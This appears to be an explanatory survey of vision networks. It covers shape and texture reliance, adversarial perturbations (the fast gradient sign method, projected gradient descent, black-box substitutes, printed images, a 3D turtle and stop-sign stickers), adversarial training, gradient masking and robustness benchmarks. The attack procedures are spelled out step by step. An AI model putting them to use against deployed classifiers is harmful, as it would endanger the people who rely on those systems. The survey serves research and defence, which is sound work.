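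Burgert and colleagues also point out that style transfer covers the background, so the elephant skin fills the whole picture while the cat's shape occupies only part of it. A network that averages its features over the whole image therefore receives more evidence for the elephant. In a control experiment, Geirhos and colleagues filled black silhouettes with texture and left the background white. The networks' texture bias was weaker, which fits this objection.

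The last objection is that participants answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have nudged them towards shape when they were unsure. Geirhos and colleagues told another ten people to ignore shape and name the texture, but they still often chose the shape. That suggests a strong human habit of relying on shape, but this group also used icons, which may have influenced them too.

Burgert and colleagues distinguish preferring a cue from relying on it. For example, a classifier might add 3 points to a class for matching texture and 2 for matching shape. Shown a cat with elephant skin, it answers "elephant" by 3 points to 2. Texture outweighs shape whenever the two conflict, so the classifier's shape bias is zero. But it can still recognize an ordinary cat with the fur smoothed away, because "cat" gets 2 points for shape and every other class gets none. The classifier prefers texture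 without relying on it. Reliance seems more relevant than preference for real photographs, where the cues normally agree.

### Removing one cue at a time

To measure reliance, Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time and recorded how much of the original accuracy remained. They took 50 ImageNet photographs from each of 16 categories, 800 in all, mostly ones that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence. Each photograph had four altered versions:

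- **Without texture:** a filter averaged neighbouring pixels of similar colour, which smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges.
- **Without global shape:** they cut the image into a 3×3 grid and shuffled the nine pieces.
- **Without local shape:** they did the same with a 6×6 grid, whose 36 pieces are about 37 pixels wide.
- **Without colour:** they converted the image to greyscale.

Twenty people took part. Each saw only one version of a photograph, for 200 milliseconds, and chose from an alphabetical list of category names or clicked "not clear". These are the shares of original accuracy that remained:

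| | No texture | No global shape | No local shape | No colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 80% | 83% | 28% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% | 95% |
| ConvNeXtV2 | 93% | 95% | 65% | 97% |
| ConvMixer | 82% | 92% | 44% | 89% |
| EfficientNet | 89% | 87% | 24% | 99% |
| MobileNetV3 | 76% | 80% | 22% | 86% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy without texture and nearly three quarters without local shape. This conflicts less with the BagNet results than it seems to, because only about one in forty of the 33×33 squares a BagNet uses would lie entirely inside a 37-pixel-wide piece. The shuffling therefore destroys most of the local evidence that Brendel and Bethge found sufficient.

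The two ResNet-50s have the same design and learned from the same ImageNet photographs. The standard network was trained for about 100 passes through them, with random cropping and mirroring. The modern recipe used 600 passes and much heavier augmentation, including blending two photographs, pasting a rectangle from one into another (CutMix) and blanking out rectangles (random erasing). It closed about 70% of the gap between the standard network and people. If convolution made networks dependent on local shape, both should have failed about equally.

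Pasted rectangles resemble shuffled pieces, so the modern network might merely have learned to ignore straight borders. Burgert and colleagues tested this by drawing the lines of a shuffled 8×8 grid over intact images. The standard network scored 54% on these and the modern network 55%. When the pieces were actually shuffled, the networks scored 7% and 34% respectively. Borders do a lot of damage, but tolerance of borders doesn't explain the modern network's advantage. That network may still have learned to recognise objects from displaced fragments, which is a different skill from seeing shapes as people do.

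The scoring rule also made the networks look worse. Burgert and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if the network gave the correct category a probability above 50%. When they instead accepted the network's most probable category, the figures without local shape rose from 28% to 36% for the standard ResNet-50, from 62% to 67% for the modern one, and from 65% to 75% for ConvNeXtV2, which is about the same as for people.

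MobileNetV3, EfficientNet and ConvMixer kept the weakness despite elaborate training. Burgert and colleagues suggest that their architecture or limited capacity may be responsible. MobileNetV3 has 5.4 million weights, about a fifth as many as ResNet-50, but capacity can't explain EfficientNet, which has 30 million and was also trained on 300 million images. Another possible explanation is the training recipe. According to the settings that Burgert and colleagues compiled, the modern ResNet-50 and ConvNeXtV2 were trained with CutMix, while MobileNetV3 and EfficientNet were not. ConvMixer doesn't fit this explanation, because it was trained with both CutMix and random erasing and still kept only 44%. Retraining these networks with the same recipe would separate the explanations. Until someone does, the architecture may still be partly responsible.

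The type of training image also mattered. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50s with the same basic augmentation on satellite and aerial images, where a field or a housing estate is largely a repeated pattern. These networks depended much more on texture. Those trained on medical images tended to depend more on colour.

### Replies to the 2025 paper

The most direct reply reverses the ranking. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that shuffling may simply do more damage than smoothing. A larger loss of accuracy would then reveal little about which cue a network depends on. To put both on one scale, they describe every image by a fixed set of hand-designed features and calculate

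J = spread between the category averages ÷ spread within the categories.

The damage is 1 − J(altered images) ÷ J(clean images). If J falls from 2 to 1.5, the damage is 0.25. At equal damage, removing texture reduced accuracy more than removing shape did in all five convolutional networks tested.

But Jiang and colleagues also changed how they removed each cue. They removed texture with Gaussian blur, which softens outlines as well as surfaces. Burgert and colleagues found that this blur preserved about 66% of an image's edge structure, while their own filter preserved 80%. Jiang and colleagues removed shape by bending the image smoothly instead of cutting it up, and bending leaves many small contours intact. A network that depends on small contours would lose more from the blur than from the bending, so the result fits either account. Jiang and colleagues limit their conclusion to the operations,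 networks and features they used.

The dispute is partly about how to define texture and shape. Geirhos and colleagues call a crowd of bottles a texture, while Burgert and colleagues would count the outline of each bottle as local shape. Both groups found that ordinary ImageNet training makes networks depend heavily on small-scale structure.

Kim and colleagues found a more even balance between shape and texture by showing networks each cue separately. They scored each cue by the average of 1 ÷ rank, where rank is the right answer's position in the network's ranking of all its classes. A ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, where 0.5 is neutral, and 0.77 on the older conflict pictures. Some of the balance comes from their choice of categories, which people and networks could recognise from one cue alone, such as clocks by shape and strawberries by texture.

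Some researchers still blame the architecture. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, argues that texture bias is "rooted in architectural inductive biases" and that neither more data nor augmentation will fix it. The accompanying paper, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, reports that standard convolutional networks consistently favor texture over global shape in tightly controlled images, and warns against mistaking sensitivity to local contours for an understanding of the whole shape.

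The warning is fair, because a network that ignored the arrangement of the nine shuffled pieces would also do well on Burgert and colleagues' test, so the test can't show that networks use global shape. The claim that training cannot help is harder to defend, given that training on stylised images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. Geirhos and colleagues also trained BagNets limited to 33×33-pixel squares on these images, and the right class was among their top five guesses only 48.9% of the time, compared with 79.0% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50, which is also convolutional, must therefore have learned to combine evidence across larger parts of the image rather than merely switching from textures to small contours.

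## Adversarial perturbations: the panda labelled a gibbon

GoogLeNet, a convolutional network from 2014, labelled a photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy changed each of the photograph's pixel values by roughly one brightness step out of 255. The network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, although a person sees the same panda in both pictures.

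### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, had found the effect a year earlier. They wanted the smallest change r that would make a network give an image x some wrong label l. An exact search is too hard, so they used an optimisation program to minimise

c × (size of r) + loss(x + r, l)

while keeping every pixel value in its permitted range. The loss is the same kind as in training, but here the weights stay fixed and the pixels change. The number c sets how much a large change counts against a solution, and they searched for a value that gave a small change and still produced the wrong label.

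Small changes to photographs of unrelated things made AlexNet label them all "ostrich". The average change was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. The method for finding these changes worked on every image and every network tested.

Random noise did far less damage than adversarial changes. On handwritten digits, adversarial changes of about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

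### Attacks on classifiers without convolution

Some of the classifiers in that study had no convolutional layers, and some had no hidden layers at all. An average change of 0.062 was enough to make a linear digit classifier get every image wrong. For two networks with two hidden layers each, the figures were 0.058 and 0.065, so the extra layers made almost no difference.

Other researchers had attacked simpler learners long before. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the field back to 2004, when researchers showed that a few well-chosen changes to the wording of a spam email could get it past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked support vector machines, including one that told handwritten 3s from 7s. They used that machine's gradient, which gives how fast the output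 changes with each pixel, to alter a 3 until the machine classified it as a 7, although it looked only slightly like one. They also attacked detectors that identify malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Adding five to ten keywords nearly always got a malicious file past a linear detector.

None of these classifiers slides filters over an image, so convolution can't be necessary for the effect. Convolution could still make a network more or less vulnerable than another design.

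### The fast gradient sign method

The panda attack needs only one gradient calculation. Backpropagation, the procedure that tells training how to adjust the weights, can also compute how fast the loss rises with each pixel value. Call that slope g(i) for pixel value i. If the changes η(i) are small, the loss rises by about

g(1) × η(1) + g(2) × η(2) + … + g(n) × η(n).

Suppose the attacker may change each value by at most ε. Each term depends on only one pixel value, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. Where the slope is positive, the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative, −ε. The whole attack is therefore

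altered image = image + ε × sign(gradient of the loss),

and the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the slopes' sizes. With three pixel values whose slopes are 0.2, −0.5 and 0.1, and an ε of 1, the changes are +1, −1 and +1, and the loss rises by 0.8.

Goodfellow and colleagues tried this fast gradient sign method on several classifiers. When they changed the pixels in images of handwritten digits by a quarter of the brightness range, a linear classifier got 99.9% of the altered images wrong. A deeper network got 89.4% wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its mistakes. These changes are easy to see, but people can still read the digits. On CIFAR-10, a convolutional network got 87.15% wrong with a smaller change.

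### Why chosen changes do more than noise

Suppose a classifier multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. The weights all have the same size m, but some are positive and some are negative. A 224×224 colour image has 150,528 values, and each changes by 1/255.

If each change has the same sign as its weight, every product raises the score by m/255, and all 150,528 products together raise it by about 590m. If the signs are random, roughly half the products raise the score and half lower it, so most of the effect cancels. The remainder typically grows with the square root of the number of values. The square root of 150,528 is about 388, so the score moves by about 388 × m/255, or 1.5m.

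Random noise would have to be 388 times as strong as the adversarial perturbation to change the score as much, but a pixel value can change by at most 255 steps. This linear argument, from Goodfellow and colleagues, requires only a large number of inputs and a nearly linear response, not convolution.

The argument leaves out how far the score has to move before the label changes. If the right class led by 75,000m, a push of 590m would not change the label. In trained networks the lead is evidently much smaller, and the arithmetic doesn't explain why. One later explanation is that the perturbations exploit real but fragile patterns in the training images.

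It is also unclear how linear deep networks are. *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it on networks built from linear pieces. An image and its altered version usually lay on different pieces, and the network switched pieces more often along the attack's direction than along random ones. The paper concludes that this falsifies the explanation's basic assumption. That seems right for exact linearity, but a line with many slight bends can still be nearly straight, so a looser version of the argument could still hold.

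Results on ImageNet also raise doubts about the linear argument. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) attacked Inception v3, another convolutional network, on all 50,000 validation images. The fast method halved its accuracy with changes of only 2 brightness steps, but changes of up to 32 steps did hardly any more damage. In a nearly linear network, changes 16 times as large should have caused many more errors. The linear argument explains the difference between noise and chosen changes well, but it explains the effect of larger changes less well.

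### The perturbation budget

Researchers call the limit ε the perturbation budget. With a budget of 4/255, a pixel value of 100 has to stay between 96 and 104. A claim that a network is robust means little without a stated budget, because a large enough budget lets an attacker replace the picture of the panda with a picture of a gibbon.

Researchers commonly limit the change to each pixel value, but Szegedy and colleagues measured the overall size of the change, and Biggio and colleagues limited the sum of all the changes. All these limits only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel can change values along a sharp edge by 100 steps or more, far beyond the usual limits, and nobody would see it.

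### Projected gradient descent

The fast method calculates the slopes once, at the original image, and they may change as soon as the pixels do. Projected gradient descent takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one:

1. Start from a random point within the budget.
2. Calculate the slope of the loss for every pixel value.
3. Move each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss.
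4. Bring any value that has left the budget, or the range from 0 to 255, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.
6. Start again from other random points and keep the image with the highest loss.

Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100 and a budget of 4, and the attack starts it at 103 and moves it by 2 each round. If the slope is positive, the value rises to 105, and step 4 returns it to 104, the upper limit. By the next round the other pixels have changed too, and the slope may have turned negative, in which case the value drops to 102. The fast method can't make this kind of correction.

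Kurakin and colleagues used an earlier version without the random start. In one variant, they adjusted the image towards the label the network rated least likely, because on ImageNet an ordinary attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. With a budget of 16/255, this variant reduced Inception v3's accuracy to 1% on 102 images.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested how much the attack's starting point matters by running it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at different altered images, but their final losses were very similar. They conjecture that no other attack that relies only on gradients will do much better. They also used the attack to train more robust networks.

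A failed gradient attack doesn't prove that a network is robust. When Biggio and colleagues attacked small neural networks that detected malicious PDFs, the output was almost flat around many of the files, so the gradient gave no useful direction and the attack stalled. When they added a term that pulled each file towards typical harmless files, the attack succeeded far more often.

### Attacks without access to the network

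All these methods use backpropagation, which requires the network's weights, so researchers call them white-box attacks. In a grey-box attack, the attacker knows part of the system, such as the type of classifier, but not its trained weights. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and see the classifier's outputs.

An attacker who receives confidence scores can estimate the slopes by changing a pixel slightly and checking how the score moves. Doing this for every value of a 224×224 image would take more than 150,000 queries. The attacker can use fewer queries by training a substitute network, attacking that with full access, and hoping that the altered image also fools the target. Biggio and colleagues trained their substitutes on only 100 files, labelled by the detector under attack, and got past the detector almost as often as with full knowledge of it.

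Biggio and Roli point out that the term "black box" overstates the attacker's ignorance. Anyone who attacks an animal classifier, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it learned from pictures of animals.

### Printed images, a turtle and a stop sign

An attacker in the street can't edit the file that a camera produces. To find out whether perturbations survive a camera, Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and gave the cropped photographs to Inception v3. These are some of the accuracies, each measured on about 100 randomly chosen images:

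| Attack | Budget | Altered file | Photo of altered print | Photo of unaltered print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 4/255 | 33.3% | 52.9% | 72.5% |
| Fast | 16/255 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Iterative | 16/255 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Least likely class | 16/255 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

The attack that worked best on the image files lost most of its effect once the images were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that its repeated small steps produce finer patterns, which printing and photography destroy more easily. They took the photographs in normal indoor light with the phone pointing almost straight at the page, and had not tried to make the perturbations robust to this process.

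*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) describes an attack that calculates the loss from the network's predictions on photographs of the printed images. With perturbation limits between 2/255 and 16/255, accuracy fell to zero in many cases, though the test used only six images.

Fooling a classifier with a solid object is harder, because the camera may see it from any side. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, designed a colour pattern for a 3D-printed turtle. At every step of the optimisation, they rendered the turtle in many random positions, distances and lighting conditions, then adjusted the pattern to raise the average probability of "rifle" while penalising visible changes. Inception v3 labelled the finished turtle "rifle" in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints and classified it correctly in only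 two. It labelled a baseball with a similarly designed pattern "espresso" in 59 of 100. These patterns are more noticeable than the change to the panda. In simulations, the visible difference was about 100 times as large for solid objects as for flat images.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) stuck black and white rectangles on a real stop sign. A classifier of US road signs classified it as a 45 mph speed limit sign in all 15 combinations of distance and angle they tested, up to 40 feet away. They then filmed the sign from a car moving at up to 20 mph, and the attack worked in 84.8% of the frames they checked.

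The stickers are plainly visible, and Eykholt and colleagues relied on people mistaking them for graffiti. They also had full access to the classifier, a small network with three convolutional layers that distinguished only 17 kinds of sign, and they cropped the sign out of each picture by hand. With partly random crops, the attack's success rate on still images fell from 100% to about 70%.

A car would use a detector, which has to find the sign in the whole scene before naming it. The same year, another paper reported its result in its title, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of their method did fool a detector.

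### Why perturbations transfer

Perturbations often work on networks they were not made for. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images of handwritten digits into two halves and trained three networks without convolution. They altered test images to fool network A, then showed them to the other two. These are the error rates:

| Change to the test images | Network A | Different layer sizes, same half | Same layer sizes, other half |
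|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A (about 0.06) | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Same change, enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

The smallest perturbations barely crossed network A's decision boundary and often failed to fool other networks. Enlarging them made them transfer much better, even to a network trained on none of A's images. Transfer rates from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies used the same limit on perturbation size.

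Szegedy and colleagues suspected that adversarial images sit in tiny pockets, scattered so densely that one lies near almost every normal image. Two separately trained networks would be unlikely to share such pockets. Goodfellow and colleagues instead found that the wrong label persisted over a long stretch as they moved an image further in the attack's direction, so the direction mattered more than the exact point.

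The linear argument also explains transfer. Suppose a second classifier has weights of the same size m, with signs that match the first classifier's on 55% of the 150,528 pixel values. A perturbation aimed at the first classifier raises the second one's score on 55% of the values and lowers it on 45%. The net increase is a tenth of 590m, or 59m, which is still about 39 times the effect of noise. Networks that learn the same task from similar images probably agree at least this much.

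Goodfellow and colleagues tested a consequence of this idea, that a deep network and a linear classifier with similar learned weights should make similar mistakes. When both misclassified an altered digit, the linear classifier chose the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time. They also found that combining networks helped little. They trained twelve networks from different random starting points and averaged their answers, but perturbations aimed at only one network still gave the group an error rate of 87.9%.

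### Between convolutional networks and transformers

If convolution were the weakness these attacks exploit, a perturbation made using a convolutional network should have little effect on a vision transformer. Two recent studies seem relevant, and they give different impressions of how vulnerable transformers are.

Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, used adversarial patches to fool four transformers trained to tell whether a picture contains a person. The success rate ranged from 40.04% to 99.97%, and they conclude that adversarial patches transfer from convolutional networks to transformers. But they list a separate number of optimisation steps for each transformer, which suggests that they made each patch on the transformer it was meant to fool and transferred only the method, which was first developed for convolutional networks. The patches were also large,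 at 30% to 60% of the image's size, so some may have worked by hiding the person.

Two of the transformers tested shared a design but differed in pre-training. The attack succeeded on 66.40% of images against the one pre-trained on ordinary ImageNet and on 40.04% against the one pre-trained on the larger ImageNet-21K. This is only one pair, and the patches were made separately for each model, but the result suggests that training affects vulnerability even when the architecture is the same.

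In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) applied small perturbations, with size limits from 2/255 to 32/255, to four collections of medical images. Perturbations made on one transformer fooled another 91% to 93% of the time, compared with about 72% to 82% between convolutional networks. They tested transfer only within each family, never from a convolutional network to a transformer, so the higher rate doesn't establish that transformers are more vulnerable.

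Their success rates may also be too high, because the networks were trained on ImageNet and not on the medical images, and the study counts every wrong answer after the attack as a success. One of the collections has nine classes of tissue, so a network that guessed at random would be wrong 89% of the time without any attack.

Neither study measures how often a small perturbation that fools a convolutional network also fools a transformer. They do not really contradict each other, since one used large patches on a two-class task and the other used faint changes to images that its networks had never learned to classify.

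There is even less evidence on multimodal models, which handle both images and text. Cools and colleagues cite an earlier attack, AdvCLIP, in which a single patch could disrupt every task built on a compromised CLIP image encoder. Many systems reuse such encoders, so one weakness could affect many of them. But AdvCLIP used a patch and attacked the encoder itself, so it doesn't show whether a current multimodal model would call the altered panda a gibbon.

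## Adversarial training: what it gains and what it costs

If ordinary training leaves a network open to attack, one can attack it during training and correct its mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues, who made the panda image, proposed this in 2014 using their one-step attack. Mądry and colleagues developed it into adversarial training as researchers now practise it, with a stronger attack and an explicit objective:

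minimise over θ: the average over training images (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ is the network's weights, x an image, y its label and L the loss. S is the set of permitted perturbations, for example all those that change each pixel value by at most 8/255. Without the maximum, this would be ordinary training. If an image has a loss of 0.1 and the worst permitted perturbation raises it to 2.3, adversarial training tries to reduce the 2.3 rather than the 0.1 that ordinary training would try to reduce.

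### One training step

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8/255 and trained as follows:

1. Take a batch of images, cropped and mirrored at random as usual.
2. Add a random perturbation within the budget to each image.
3. Keep the weights fixed and run seven rounds of projected gradient descent, moving each pixel value by two brightness steps per round.
4. Calculate the loss on the altered images, with their original labels.
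5. Keep the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower that loss.

The attack starts afresh each time an image comes up, because the weights have changed since the last time.

Changing the weights also changes which perturbation is worst, and step 5 doesn't account for this. Danskin's theorem shows that for smooth functions, the gradient at the worst perturbation still gives a direction that lowers the objective. The theorem doesn't strictly apply here, because networks with ReLU aren't smooth and seven rounds find only an approximately worst perturbation. The loss still fell steadily in the experiments.

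Mądry and colleagues trained the same wide ResNet in three ways. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under attack:

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack | Accuracy under projected gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
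| Altered by the one-step attack | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Altered by projected gradient descent | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The network trained on one-step attacks did better on images perturbed by those attacks than on clean ones, but the stronger attack fooled it every time. One-step attacks produce such a narrow range of perturbations that the network learned to recognise them.

All three networks have the same convolutional architecture, so the rise from 3.5% to 45.8% came from training. The best of them still misclassified more than half of the attacked images. Network size also mattered. A narrower ResNet reached 79.4% clean and 43.7% robust accuracy with the same training. Very small networks could learn to classify handwritten digits from ordinary images, but when trained against the strong attack, they gave every image the same label.

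Adversarial training lowers clean accuracy partly because it teaches the network to ignore some useful cues. Suppose one patch is on average 6 brightness steps lighter in cats than in dogs. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 8 steps can darken the patch in every cat and lighten it in every dog, which reverses the difference. A network trained against this attacker learns to ignore the patch, even though it would have helped on unaltered photographs.

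Whether adversarial training is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier is attacked. In the table, it lowers accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points and raises accuracy on attacked images by 42.3 points. If all mistakes are equally serious, it is worthwhile once more than about 16% of images are attacked, since 7.9 ÷ (7.9 + 42.3) = 0.157. Few classifiers face that many attacks, but a single successful attack on a security system may do far more harm than an ordinary mistake.

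### Defences that hide the gradient

A defence can also score well without making the network robust. If it hides the gradients that gradient-based attacks follow, or makes them useless, those attacks fail even though perturbations that would fool the network still exist. Researchers call this gradient masking.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the perturbation limits set by the defences' designers.

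One of the six, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes 1110000000, because it exceeds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. A brightness of 0.36 gives the same row. Because a tiny change to the pixel usually changes nothing, the slope is zero and doesn't show the attacker which way to change the pixel. Athalye and colleagues got around this by using the real encoding to calculate the network's output and a smooth approximation of it to calculate the slopes. These approximate slopes were accurate enough to reduce the accuracy of a network defended by the encoding alone to 0%.

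Other defences altered the image at random before classifying it, so the slopes from one run misled the attacker about the next. Attackers overcame this by averaging the slopes over many random alterations. Similar averaging over viewpoints had produced the turtle that Inception v3 classified as a rifle. A third group of defences passed the image through so many repeated calculations that the slopes shrank towards zero or grew extremely large.

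Athalye and colleagues also list some warning signs of masking:

- A one-step attack does better than one with many steps.
- An attacker without access to the network does better than one with full access.
- Random guessing finds harmful perturbations where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget does not lead to more successful attacks.
- Some attacks fail even with an unlimited budget.

Athalye and colleagues measured the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10 at 47%, close to the original 45.8%. But a related network for handwritten digits masked its gradients when the attacker was limited in the overall size of the change instead of the change to each pixel. Its first layer had learned to turn grey values into black or white, which leaves the gradients close to zero. Gradient attacks rarely succeeded, but an attack that uses only the network's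 answers showed that it was much more fragile. Gradient masking can therefore arise from training without anyone designing it.

### AutoAttack and RobustBench

A researcher who tests a new defence has some incentive not to attack it too hard, and may also choose the attack's settings badly by accident. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, addressed both problems with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that leaves the researcher no settings to tune:

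- **Auto-PGD with the usual loss** is projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size.
- **Auto-PGD with a ratio loss** aims at particular wrong labels. Its loss divides one gap between class scores by another, so a network can't weaken the attack by multiplying all its scores.
- **FAB** looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class.
- **Square Attack** uses no gradients. It changes random squares of the image and keeps the changes that help.

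Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) attributes AutoAttack's popularity to its fixed settings, its automatic checks that an attack has run long enough, and the variety of its attacks. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) reports that a reduced version, with three attacks and a quarter of the test images, gave accuracies about half a percentage point higher than the public ones.

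The public scores come from RobustBench, a leaderboard that runs AutoAttack on submitted networks. A defence can resist AutoAttack but fail against other attacks, so RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which are designed for one particular defence. A separate "best known" column gives the lowest robust accuracy that any attack has produced for each network.

MeanSparse has the highest AutoAttack score on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, at 75.28%. It modifies an already robust network by replacing feature values close to their average with the average itself. This flattens the slopes, much as thermometer encoding does. When researchers applied the smooth-approximation technique of Athalye and colleagues, the score fell to 73.10%. RobustBench therefore ranks MeanSparse second, behind the unmodified network, which has 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy.

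The same thing happened in two other cases on RobustBench:

| Data and original network | Original, best known | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In each case the addition raised the AutoAttack score, but the best known figure was below the original network's, so the addition may never have made the networks more robust. Another entry, which adds a differential equation to the network, dropped from 71.28% to 64.20%. Four published defences near the bottom of the list have robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%, hardly better than the 0% of an ordinary network.

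The original adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04% on the leaderboard, so the best known figure has risen by about 30 points since 2017. The leading networks are wide ResNets trained with the same basic min-max method, but with far more computation and millions of artificial training images.

### The cost in clean accuracy

Papers on robust networks usually report clean and robust accuracy but not what the same network would have achieved with ordinary training. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, supplied that comparison for all 186 robust networks on RobustBench. They fall into four tracks, each with its own dataset and budget. For each network, Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of several ordinarily trained references, including the best one known, the best one at the time and one with the same architecture:

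| Track | Networks | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Gap to the same or a similar architecture | Gap, exact matches only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel value | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | −7.6 points | −7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, limit of 0.5 on overall size | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | −3.5 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 per pixel value | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | −17.5 points | −14.0 points |
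| ImageNet, 4/255 per pixel value | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | −8.5 points | −8.5 points |

The ImageNet figure is the most trustworthy, because Bunzel found an exact architectural match for all 30 networks. The gaps ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. On the other tracks, more than half of the matches are approximate. For example, a WideResNet with 40 layers stands in for one with 70, because nobody had published a result for the larger network with ordinary training.

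Even two networks with exactly the same architecture may have had quite different training recipes, because Bunzel took the ordinary accuracies from published sources. Many of the ImageNet baselines use an older recipe, and a newer one would probably have widened the accuracy gap. On CIFAR-10, about a quarter of the robust networks had extra training data, which may hide some of the accuracy lost through adversarial training.

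The average gap to the best ordinary ImageNet network was 17.9 points. This figure is less useful here because that network was CoCa, a model of images and text that reached 91% accuracy, and much of the gap is unrelated to adversarial training.

The loss of clean accuracy has shrunk over time. Robust ImageNet networks published in 2019 had a mean clean accuracy of 62.6%, compared with 77.4% for those published in 2024. Combining an ordinary network with a robust one can also recover some clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, MixedNUTS does this and reaches 95.19% clean accuracy, and the best known estimate of its robust accuracy is 69.71%. It scores 1.5 points higher than the leader on clean images and 4 points lower under attack.

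### Scaling up, and images that fool people too

The leading CIFAR-10 network comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. They wanted to know whether larger networks and more data would eventually solve the problem. They trained wide ResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million artificial images, then fitted a formula to the results. For artificial images as good as real ones, it simplifies to

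loss = A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β + E,

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as N and D grow. E remains however large they become.

The researchers used the formula to help divide their computing budget between weights and images. One network used as much computation as the previous record holder, with less than a third of the weights, and was about one point more robust. A larger run produced the record of 73.71%.

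Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% as adversarial training is scaled up. Reaching that level would take about 10^30 arithmetic operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors then available. These estimates extrapolate far beyond any network the team trained and assume that nobody finds a better method.

To see what might explain the ceiling, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had fooled their best network. Three team members and GPT-4, a language model that accepts images, each classified every image and rated their confidence as high or low. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters chose the original label, or if one person did so with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid.

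Some of the invalid images no longer showed any clear object. In 39% of them, most of the people made the same mistake as the network, because the perturbation had made a horse, for example, look like another animal. A budget of 8/255 is evidently enough to do this in some 32×32-pixel images. The label "horse" is then no longer right, and a network that predicts another label has not clearly failed.

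On average, people correctly classified about 64% of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. If they would also have classified the other 7,371 correctly, their accuracy on the whole test would be 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. Removing the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate from 90.46% to 96.46%.

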